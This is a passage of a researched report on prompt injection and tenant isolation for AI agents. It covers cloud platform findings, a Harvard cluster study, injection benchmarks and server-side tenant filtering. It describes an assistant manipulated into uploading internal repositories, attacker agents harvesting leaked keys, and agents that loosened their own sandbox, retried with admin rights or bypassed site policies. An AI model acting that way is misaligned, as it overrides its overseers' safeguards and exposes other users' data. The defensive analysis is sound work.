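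AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Cloud platforms do normally give a program credentials for its role, and a customer who had written a narrow role would have lost only one agent. But AWS wrote the default role and later removed most of the permissions that made the attack serious, which suggests that agents did not need them. Cornelißen considers only the first step new, because it now takes just a sentence in a chat, and says cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

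Besides Zenity, two other security companies found AgentCore's ready-made roles too broad. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit, which creates a role automatically when a developer deploys an agent. The policy it generated made it possible to reach other agents' memory, where the platform keeps their conversations with users. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* found that the same toolkit's role applied across the whole account to the platform's memory, code interpreter, runtime and store of software images. Mitigant sells cloud security testing, but its description agrees with the other two.

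Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (September 2026) reported that BeyondTrust reached AgentCore credentials by a different route. AgentCore's Python software kit includes a helper that installs packages in a sandbox. BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could make the helper run any command an attacker chose. AWS replaced the faulty check in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust got around the new one, and AWS closed the second gap in version 1.18.1.

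The attack required a vulnerable version of the kit, a sandbox with a role attached and a way for the attacker to influence the package name. An agent could give the attacker that influence, for example by reading a list of required packages in an untrusted code repository. The attack did not breach the sandbox's isolation. The attacker's next steps depended on the role's permissions, and the resulting activity could look like normal application traffic in AWS's logs.

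AWS gave both BeyondTrust flaws catalogue numbers and severity scores of 7.3 out of 10 on one common scale and 8.4 on its successor. The contrast with its answer to Zenity is odd. A package name that runs a command is plainly a bug, but an overly permissive role works as written, so it falls outside the usual definition of a vulnerability even when it exposes more data. AWS announced a service at re:Invent 2026 that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

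Google's agent platform has had the same problem as AWS. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only a single edit permission to compromise one agent, which could then take over every other agent in the same project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources. This attacker starts with more access than Zenity's did, since permission to edit is a higher privilege than permission to chat. The outcome is similar because in both cases the platform's boundary enclosed the whole collection of agents.

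Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives agents identities based on a *blueprint*, a template that an outside supplier can provide to many organisations. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrated that an attacker who controls the blueprint can add a login credential to it and then sign in as any agent based on it, in any organisation. The attacker does not need to prompt a model. Datadog notes that Entra's older scheme for ordinary applications has the same property and likens the result to the attacks of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Microsoft attributes to Russia. Unlike an ordinary application, however, a privileged agent may hold wide access inside each organisation that has installed it.

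### Misuse of legitimate permissions

Narrower roles would have helped less in a test that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, described in September 2026. The testers targeted an organisation's internal AI assistant, which managed its code repositories and the automated pipelines that build and release software. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, they convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' repository.

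Reading the repositories was part of the assistant's job, and GitHub was on the organisation's list of approved sites. That approval also covered the testers' GitHub account, since it has the same address as the organisation's. This reverses Hardy's story, because the assistant needed its own authority only to read, and the attacker supplied the authority to write.

The organisation had commissioned this demonstration, so there was no product vendor to respond and no patch. Mandiant recommends that organisations decide what each agent is allowed to access and record agents' calls between applications, their access to sensitive data and their outgoing network traffic. A record of outgoing traffic would have shown an upload to GitHub, which was routine for this assistant, so someone would have had to notice which account received it.

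Mandiant's report also describes an incident that caused harm without an attacker. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress. The agent had permission to make every call. No data crossed between tenants, and a spending cap would have stopped the loop.

Criminals have also injected prompts into other people's agents outside the laboratory. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to intrusions by TeamPCP, a group that tampered with software other organisations depend on and stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. Help Net Security lists prompt injection against coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners among the group's techniques. This is the clearest report here of such attacks, but how much the injections contributed is unclear because the group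 also used ordinary supply-chain methods that could have yielded the same credentials.

### Leaked credentials and attackers' own agents

The attackers in the thefts of autumn 2026 used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), and did not need injection. The user gives ARTEX an objective in plain language, and an agent plans the steps and runs the tools. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in early November, an ARTEX agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and signed in to the victim's Microsoft cloud under the application's service identity. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys.

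Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). A few days later, the FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

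Amazon described a larger campaign that began on 3 October and that it disrupted on 5 November. ARTEX agents took API keys, which are passwords for programs, from AI applications that owners had left open to the internet. The agents tested the keys and pooled them to pay for the language models that ran the campaign. Amazon learned this because the agents also attacked decoy systems and included their working notes in the requests they sent. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the notes name hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them.

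These were real thefts, and in the Microsoft case the stolen identity already had access to the vault. Unlike the hijacking cases, they are included here because any secret that an agent leaves in a visible place now stays safe for much less time. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, put nine credentials in a test repository and ran an ARTEX agent on it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that a developer had supposedly deleted but that remained in the repository's history. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. The model refused to use the credentials it found, but there was no such refusal in the Microsoft case.

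### A month of agents on Harvard's cluster

Demonstrations show what an attacker can achieve under chosen conditions, but they provide little evidence of what agents do in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues measured ordinary use on Harvard's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. They combined the scheduler's job records with observations of the login nodes. A program saved a full snapshot of each login node every five minutes, and a lighter monitor checked the list of running processes five times a second. The researchers could reconstruct the sequence of commands in a session from these samples.

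In that period, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs. Users who run coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed population but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of graphics processor time. The paper's abstract attributes these shares to users who run agents, while its later text attributes them to the agents themselves. The abstract's wording is safer, since a scientist who has an agent may still submit some jobs by hand.

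Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 21 times the human median of 0.17. Agent processes also lasted longer, with a median age of 7.5 days against 3.6 days for human ones, and they kept working through nights and weekends. A user supervising an agent by reading each command would have to read one every 17 seconds, sometimes for a week.

Per user, agents also walked through directory trees 7.9 times as often as people and ran 6.7 times as many recursive searches, which look inside every file under a directory. Zheng and colleagues discuss this as a burden on storage, but it probably matters for confidentiality too, because an agent with access to two projects can bring up files from the wrong one when it searches broadly. The study did not record whether that happened.

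#### Destructive commands

The researchers counted three kinds of command that delete files, stop processes or discard changes to code. The averages cover only users who issued the command at least once.

| Command | Issued by | Times issued | Users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deletion of files | Agents | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 |
| | Humans | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |
| Stopping a process | Agents | 5,612 | 140 | 40.1 |
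| | Humans | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Discarding uncommitted code or untracked files | Agents | 1,726 | 209 | 8.3 |
| | Humans | 141 | 31 | 4.5 |

The table counts commands, whether or not they caused damage. Most forced deletions are presumably harmless, such as clearing temporary files, and the forced form is practical for agents because it doesn't ask for confirmation. Agents also issue more commands of nearly every kind. Their command rate is 21 times the human rate, so 5.6 times as many forced deletions per user doesn't suggest that they are especially prone to deleting things. This comparison is rough because the two ratios use different denominators.

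A common form of recursive deletion command takes the directory name from a variable. In 3.5% of its uses, the variable was empty, which left the command pointing at the top of the file system. The operating system would block the deletion of other people's protected files, but the command could delete anything the account has permission to delete, including a research group's shared directories.

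#### Weakened safeguards

When something blocked their work, agents sometimes removed the obstacle instead of solving the problem. After permission errors, failed security checks or missing packages, Zheng and colleagues saw agents do the following:

- open files to every user of the cluster
- switch off the check that a remote server is genuine
- run downloaded scripts without inspecting them
- retry a command with administrator rights
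- loosen their own sandbox

Opening files to every user is the closest thing in the study to a cross-tenant exposure. It requires no attacker or injection, and it removes the separation between research groups for those files, so any other user's agent could read them without breaking a rule.

Agents also got around the site's policies. They ran computations on the shared login nodes, put production work in the test queue, and refreshed the dates on temporary files so that the automatic clean-up would not delete them. One server ended up open to the public internet with no password. The paper gives no totals for most of these acts, and graduate students do several of them too. The incidents therefore show that agents behave this way on a real cluster, but not that they do so more than people. Agents were more careful in one respect. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with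 the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people.

#### Downloads and exposed keys

Of the users with agents, 77.2% fetched something from outside the cluster through a login node, and 13.1% did so more than a hundred times. They most commonly fetched code; 58.1% copied a repository or installed a package, while only 15.6% ran a web search. This matters for designing tests of prompt injection on clusters, because much of the earlier research placed the malicious text in web pages and search results.

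16.3% of users also ran at least one third-party extension to their agents: a skill, plug-in, MCP server or hook (a script that runs automatically at certain points in the agent's work). Only 3.2% ran an MCP server. Agents on this cluster mainly ran shell commands, so a defence that inspects MCP traffic would miss most of what they did.

The researchers found 127 exposed API keys over three weeks. Users on a login node can normally list the commands others are running there, so they can see any key an agent includes in a command. The key may also remain in command histories, job scripts and logs on shared storage. An agent that later reads one of those files may copy the key into a code repository or a request to its model provider. If the repository is public, searches like those ARTEX agents run could then find the key.

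The figure of 127 doesn't separate keys exposed by agents from keys exposed by people, who have also been putting passwords in commands for decades. Secrets were therefore available on the cluster to any agent that was hijacked or simply exploring. Without that breakdown, we can't tell from the figure whether agents had made the problem worse.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Agents and people share accounts at Harvard, so the researchers separated their activity by tracing each process to the program that launched it. They labelled a process as human if it came from an interactive terminal with no known agent program behind it, and they left out processes that fitted neither group. Under this rule, an agent that a laboratory wrote itself and ran from a terminal would be labelled as human. Such errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

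Very short commands can also finish between two samples. Zheng and colleagues argue that this should not bias their results. That seems a little optimistic. Agents rely heavily on small commands that read a few lines of a file, so the monitor may well miss a larger share of their activity.

The bigger difficulty, acknowledged in the paper, is that people who use agents differ from people who don't. Scientists who write a lot of code and run many experiments are probably among the first to adopt a coding agent, and they would have issued more commands and deleted more files than other users even without one. Comparing the same people before and after they adopted an agent would separate the agent's effect from these existing differences. The data also come from one university in one summer month, and other sites have stricter rules about what can run on a login node.

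The study measured how exposed users were to prompt injection. Most users with agents brought in outside text, and the agents could do damage under their users' accounts. The study reports no case in which planted text redirected an agent, but its method was poorly suited to finding one. The monitor recorded the commands that agents ran, and to recognise a hijacked session the researchers would also have needed to know what each user had asked for.

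## The case for training and instructing the model to refuse

None of the controls Li compared can access the user's request, so none can detect that an agent debugging a job in project A has no reason to open project B. By contrast, when the agent reaches the planted passage in the log, the model's context contains the scientist's request, the rest of the log and the passage itself, which is probably all a careful person would need to notice something wrong. Gaire and colleagues similarly note that a traditional firewall cannot inspect the intent behind an MCP message, but they add that a model's safety filters cannot detect the later effects of a tool call. For example, a model's context may include the reason for deleting a temporary directory but not the fact that another group's jobs are using it.

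A model can also refuse things that nobody thought to forbid. In Mandiant's test, the organisation had approved GitHub, so a list of permitted sites did not stop the assistant from uploading internal code to the testers' repository. A more suspicious model could have refused because the conversation contained an access token from an unverified source and a request to copy out sensitive repositories. The assistant in the test complied, which is a fair point against relying on similar models.

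OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains some evidence that training can produce this sort of restraint. OpenAI tested its models in realistic messaging, email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. The rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Neither model was given written rules about when to ask for approval in this comparison, so the improvement came from the model itself.

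The strongest argument may be practical. A university cannot easily rewrite its scheduler and file system to record what each job is for, and a hotel service with years of accumulated queries has a similar problem. A more resistant model arrives as a software update. It also protects people whose system operator has done nothing, and it works through whatever tool the agent uses, whereas a repair to MCP servers would have missed most of what agents did on Harvard's cluster.

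### How the methods work

*Instruction ranking* trains a model to weigh instructions by their source. Software labels each message in the context as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI built training conversations in which a lower-ranked message contained an instruction. The model learned to follow the instruction if it fitted what the higher-ranked messages asked for, and to answer as though it were absent if it conflicted with them. This handles the README problem better than a ban on all instructions in tool results, because the model can still follow an installation step that fits the user's request while ignoring a demand for passwords.

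The leading developers still teach models the ranking, but the examples now come from an automated attacker that improves, instead of a fixed set of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to find weaknesses through self-play, a method in which a model improves by competing against other models. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks of this kind while trying to preserve its ability to finish legitimate tasks.

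Marking untrusted text reminds the model where the text came from. Microsoft researchers called their version *spotlighting* in 2024. The software puts boundary markers around a retrieved document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole document, and the system prompt tells the model to read text in this form but never take instructions from it. A character between every pair of words repeats the reminder throughout a long document, whereas a single marker at the top may be thousands of words away from the injection. In the researchers' tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% on the models of that time. Microsoft still uses it alongside hardened system prompts and a separate detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Training now provides most of the protection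 that marking once provided alone.

Structured input separates instructions from data in the input format. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues gave the model one slot for the operator's prompt and another for data, separated by reserved markers. A program removed those markers from incoming data before it reached the model, so an attacker could not forge the start of a new instruction. They then fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions, using examples with instructions planted in the data slot. Later work replaced this fine-tuning with preference training, which teaches the model to favour a good response to an injected prompt over a bad one.

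The format resembles the parameterised SQL query described earlier, but it offers no comparable guarantee. A language model still processes both slots as one sequence, and only its training makes it likely to treat them differently.

Standing rules in the system prompt are the cheapest method and the only one an ordinary operator fully controls. The hotel service could tell its agent to act only on the hotel the manager has open and to report any instruction it finds in a guest's message. Such rules can make a large difference. In the paired scenarios of Qu and colleagues, Claude Code stopped overreaching once the prompt stated what the user had authorised.

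OpenAI's workplace tests were less encouraging about rules for the newest model, Astra. A written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data disclosure, the outcome that matters most between tenants, was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A policy that named the permitted tenant might have done more than this fairly general one.

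Classifiers are separate models that check text entering or leaving the main model. An input classifier scores each tool result for signs of an injected instruction, and the software can warn the agent or withhold the text if the score passes a threshold. An output classifier checks the tool call the agent proposes and can block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes both. Its probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and *auto mode*, now the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous calls, so an attack has to get past both.

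Cross-tenant reads are harder for the output classifier to catch. Opening a result file in project B is not generally a dangerous command, so a classifier looking for dangerous commands would probably allow it. To catch these reads, the classifier would also need to see the scientist's request, and it would then have to make much the same judgement as the agent.

### Scoring usefulness and security together

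A fair test of resistance to prompt injection also has to measure whether the agent completes its users' tasks, because an agent that refuses every request is secure but useless. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard test of both. It simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text in something the agent has to read. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to the attacker.

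After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated bank or mailbox. No language model does the judging, which is sensible, since the injected text might influence a judge too. AgentDojo then gives three scores:

- *Benign utility*: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack*: the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
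- *Targeted attack success rate*: the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Utility under attack and attack success don't add up to 100%, because an agent that becomes suspicious of the bill and stops has failed the user without helping the attacker. If a defence lowers attack success from 20% to 2% but also lowers utility under attack from 70% to 40%, most operators would switch it off, and the attack success figures alone wouldn't explain why.

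AgentDojo's scoring method has stayed useful longer than its attacks have. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, meaning their scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. It has since dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason. The newer results below measure only attack success, not how much useful work the models finished while under attack.

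### Injection results in the 2026 system cards

Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also calls it more resistant. Opus 5's injection scores are therefore a reasonable, slightly pessimistic guide to the newer model. However, in separate tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. Resistance to injection protects a user from an outsider, but a malicious tenant types requests directly, and Opus 5.5 seems less likely than Opus 5 to refuse them.

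Most of the comparable numbers come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking agents. It built its benchmark with model developers and government institutes in the UK and the US, choosing attacks submitted to the competitions that worked against several models. Anthropic's September figures use 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker's goal is an irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying private data, so an agent that only opened the wrong tenant's file might not count as a failure.

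The usual score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,804 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% | OpenAI |

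Gray Swan ran these tests under conditions that differed between models. It tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers on and its injection-specific protections off. It tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. The ranking is probably correct at the top and bottom, but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash is too small to mean much.

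For an agent that administers a shared system, Fable 5.1's failure rates by type of task are more useful than its average. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it called tools. Agents on clusters mostly write code and run commands, so the two lower rates are more relevant to them.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a July passage that put the attack success rate within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. By September, after Gray Swan had updated its attacks, those rates had risen to 4.8% and 27.0%. Part of the rise for Opus 5 may come from a change in procedure, because an older model now answered some of its requests. Still, the long-term trend is clearly downwards. The Decoder's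 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 33.6% of attackers succeeded within ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on an earlier version of the benchmark.

OpenAI also ran its own tests with GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, against 96.23% for Sol, which is roughly an eighteenfold reduction in the failure rate. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. The test was not independent, since OpenAI built both the attacker and the defence. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% is a useful corrective, although it counts 15 attempts where OpenAI's counts one.

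Anthropic warns that fixed lists of known attacks can create a false sense of security, since real attackers adapt to the defence they face. It therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through repeated trials. A new version of Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each of the same 40:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes |
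|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These rates are far higher than the 1.0% above. Anthropic regards the test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because a real attacker would rarely be able to practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed. That reasoning is fair for an outsider who plants text in a stranger's log, but it is weaker on a shared cluster, where a malicious tenant can run the same agent with the same tools and job templates, and practise in private for as long as the allocation lasts.

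All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's row came from requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate Anthropic classifier looks for people using Fable 5.1 to hack and sends suspicious requests to the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Those requests were presumably less suspicious, so this result slightly overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, but one safeguard had plainly weakened another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

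In browsers, Anthropic's results are much better. In its own test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks that professionals had developed against an earlier Claude model. Fable 5.1 failed in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Earlier in the summer, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had also reported no failures for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Zero failures in 1,100 attempts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.27%, even if every attempt is independent.

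All this describes the best models, but the operator of a shared system often doesn't choose the model. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the firm says it funds itself, found far wider differences between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia helped develop twelve of the tracker's tests and still placed last, which suggests that Gray Swan didn't favor its partners.

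A scientist who runs a free model on the cluster's own processors, perhaps to keep data on site, may therefore have an agent that almost any determined attacker can redirect. Choosing a cheaper model to save money can also make an agent easier to redirect, though to a lesser extent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, designed for quick and repetitive work, was less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An organisation with 200,000 tool calls a day is likely to have that kind of work.

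### Low failure rates at high volume

The main objection to relying on refusal is that a small failure rate, multiplied by enough calls, still produces failures. Take an invented service whose agents make 200,000 tool calls a day. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 returns injected text and that the model complies with 1% of the injections it reads. The expected number of successes per day is

200,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 0.2

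which is one every five days, or 73 a year. A conventional access check that works has no comparable rate, since it refuses the 200,000th improper request as reliably as the first. When the service keeps many tenants' records within an agent's reach, one success every five days is far too many.

The result depends heavily on the model. At the failure rates from OpenAI's own indirect tests, the same service would have about five successful attacks a week using Sol and one every 24 days using Astra. These numbers are only illustrations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages are rates of successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, and it could be far too low for a service that reads public error reports.

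Defenders of this approach reply that nobody proposes to rely on the model's refusal alone, and that each layer reduces a different factor in the product. Suppose the service stops copying outsiders' raw text into its logs, which halves the number of injections from 20 a day to 10. An input classifier catches 80% of those, leaving 2. The model complies with 0.2% of what remains, and an output classifier blocks half of the resulting calls:

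10 × 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.002

That is one successful attack every 500 days, a hundredfold improvement, and no single layer had to be especially good. Many organisations accept a higher rate of successful phishing against their staff.

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, and the Shade results give reason to doubt that. Probes removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5. Had they removed the same share on Sonnet 5, the attack success rate on that model would have dropped from 19.47% to about 4%. It dropped only to 15.76%, so most of the attacks that got past Sonnet 5 seem to have got past the probes too. This would be expected if subtle injections are hard for every language model in similar ways. The true rate for the invented service would then be somewhere between one success every five days and one every 500, and the operator would find it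 hard to know where.

Classifiers also raise false alarms. If the input classifier wrongly flags one harmless result in a thousand, the service gets about 200 false alarms a day against 8 correct ones. Blocking everything flagged will interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and a person asked to review the alarms will soon approve them without reading them. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but also lets more injections through.

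Successful attacks would probably also come bunched together. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A passage that works against one agent on a cluster is likely to work against others running the same model, so the service might go a year without an incident and then have fifty in an afternoon. However rare successful attacks become, refusal doesn't limit how many tenants' records each one can reach. That depends on the agent's entitlement, and shrinking it requires rules enforced outside the model.

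## The case for removing the choice of tenant from the agent

Baig and colleagues propose a design that is meant to stay secure even if the model complies with every request. They assume the attacker completely controls the agent, including which tools it calls and what it writes in every argument, and then ask which records the attacker can obtain. The answer doesn't depend on how often prompt injections succeed, so it stays the same if the operator switches to a cheaper model.

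The central change is to the list of arguments that a tool accepts. A conventional booking tool might have this form:

`get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`

The replacement has no place for the hotel number that the model would otherwise fill in:

`get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)`

The server uses the user's login to determine which hotels the call covers. An attacker who controls everything the model writes therefore still cannot select another hotel. The researchers' MCP test server also refused any call that included a hotel number. Some products already work partly this way. *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, from the documentation for Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, describes "authenticated parameters", which software fills in from the user's login token.

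### Five invariants

Removing the argument is the first of five properties that Baig and colleagues call *invariants*, because they should hold whatever the agent does.

The second is that the server takes the user's scope only from a signed credential. When a manager logs in, the identity provider issues a token that lists the manager's hotels and role, and signs it with a private key. Adding a hotel to the token invalidates the signature. A proxy in front of the server also deletes any identity information the caller puts in the request headers. The signature is essential because in the agent trials, where the scope was in an unsigned file, some agents with a command shell changed the file and read another hotel's bookings. The deployed server rejected all seven kinds of missing, expired or altered credentials that the researchers tried, but they did not test whether it accepts a valid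 one.

Reading the token correctly took care because Python's usual pattern for a digit also matches digits in Arabic and Devanagari script, which Python then converts to ordinary numbers. Several groups that looked different to an administrator could therefore have granted access to the same hotel. The researchers found this during development and now accept only the digits 0 to 9.

The third invariant is that tenant filtering happens below the tool. If developers have to add the tenant filter in each tool, a service with 40 tools and 25 tables has up to 1,000 places where someone can forget it. Baig and colleagues move the filter to a single layer that every query passes through.

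Leaving the filter to the model would be worse. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries when each user's role allowed access only to certain rows, such as those for one department or region. On 298 combinations of question and role, the violation rate was 2.82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.34% for DeepSeek-Coder. Both models are now old, and this was a small side study, but even the lower rate is far too high for a boundary between customers.

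The fourth invariant extends the filter to every table that a query joins, which stops the leak through the hotels' shared guest registry. Suppose a guest first stays at hotel A, which creates a record with her name and telephone number. She later books a room at hotel B, and the booking points to the record that A created:

| Table | Row | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Booking 501, for guest 88 | Hotel B |
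| Guests | Guest 88, with name and telephone number | Hotel A |

A query for hotel B's bookings that also looks up each guest will return hotel A's record, because the condition "hotel is B" applies only to the bookings table.

Baig and colleagues prevent this by making programmers declare each join instead of writing it as free text. The software then adds a condition that both rows belong to the same hotel, and records the joined table in the audit log. The older log named only the main table, so nobody could have found the leak there afterwards. About two fifths of the relationships they audited crossed a tenant boundary at least once. Two relationships starting from the same table crossed in 15.72% and 0.0014% of rows, so an operator has to measure the rate for each relationship.

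The extra condition probably has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. In the example, hotel B could no longer see the name of its own guest, because the only record of her belongs to hotel A. A service with a shared guest registry would need to give B its own copy of the record or decide explicitly which fields the hotels may share.

The last invariant is that all tool results pass through one redaction function, which masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. Guest names stay visible because the front desk needs them. In a random sample of 500 records, the function masked every telephone number. It selects data by column name, so it also masks a switchboard number in a column called "phone" and would miss a telephone number in a column called "notes". It deliberately has no off switch. Redaction limits the harm from reads that the other four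 invariants allow, including reads within a single hotel.

### What a bypass yields

The tenant filter can be in the database or in one module of the application. To enforce it in MySQL, which the hotel service uses, the operator creates *views*, stored queries that behave like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the tool server's account can read the views but not the underlying tables. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have a built-in equivalent called row-level security.

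Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a commercial version for its AlloyDB database. The application supplies the customer's identifier separately from the query, and the view returns only that customer's rows, however the query is worded. Google Cloud recommends these views for queries that a model has translated from ordinary language.

The alternative is an application module that builds every query and adds the tenant filter itself. It accepts only query objects it has built, so a programmer who passes it plain SQL gets an error. The researchers also tried four times to widen the filter to another tenant through the conditions they gave the module, but each attempt returned only data from the tenant that the account was entitled to see.

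The important difference is what happens when code goes around the filter:

| | Database enforcement | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must change | The production database | Application code |
| A programmer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The module raises an error |
| Code bypasses the filter | The database refuses the query | The query can return every tenant's rows |

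A module can't limit what code that bypasses it can read, because the database account behind the module can still read everything. A single maintenance script that opens its own connection is enough to expose that data. Baig and colleagues still run the module in production because changing the database there requires formal approval, but they tested the database version on a local copy. An automated analysis of the server's code found no tool that bypassed the module. This is good evidence for that version of the code, but the analysis would need to be repeated after each change.

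The module also relies on a handwritten description of the database. That description had three errors before the researchers began checking it against the database itself, and one caused queries to return deleted rows.

Services that let a model write complete queries need a different mechanism because they have no fixed tool whose arguments the operator can restrict. *Extending ResourceLink* (2025) describes a server that parses the model's SQL, inserts the tenant condition and checks the tables against an approved list. It also describes giving each tenant separate database credentials, so that the database's own policies determine which rows are visible. The paper presents this second approach as particularly robust, though it requires a separate connection pool for each tenant.

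### The security argument

Baig and colleagues argue in three steps that an attacker who controls the agent still cannot read outside the account's entitlement, *E(p)*:

1. No tool argument names a tenant, so nothing the agent writes affects which tenants the server searches.
2. The server takes the scope only from the verified token, so the scope equals *E(p)*.
3. Every query applies that scope to every table it uses, so every row returned belongs to a tenant in *E(p)*.

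They are clear that this is not a machine-checked proof, and they list four assumptions on which it depends.

- **All data leaves through the filter and the redaction function.** This is complete mediation, and the maintenance script above would violate it.
- **The identity provider's records are correct.** If an administrator grants the wrong hotel, the system will faithfully enforce the mistake.
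- **The scope doesn't change once the server has set it on a connection.** Some databases can make the setting read-only. MySQL can't, so an attacker who managed to run a command on the connection could replace it.
- **No connection carries one user's scope to the next user.** *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists a similar fault in server processes that handle several tenants and fail to reset their state between requests. Fresh database connections would not correct that.

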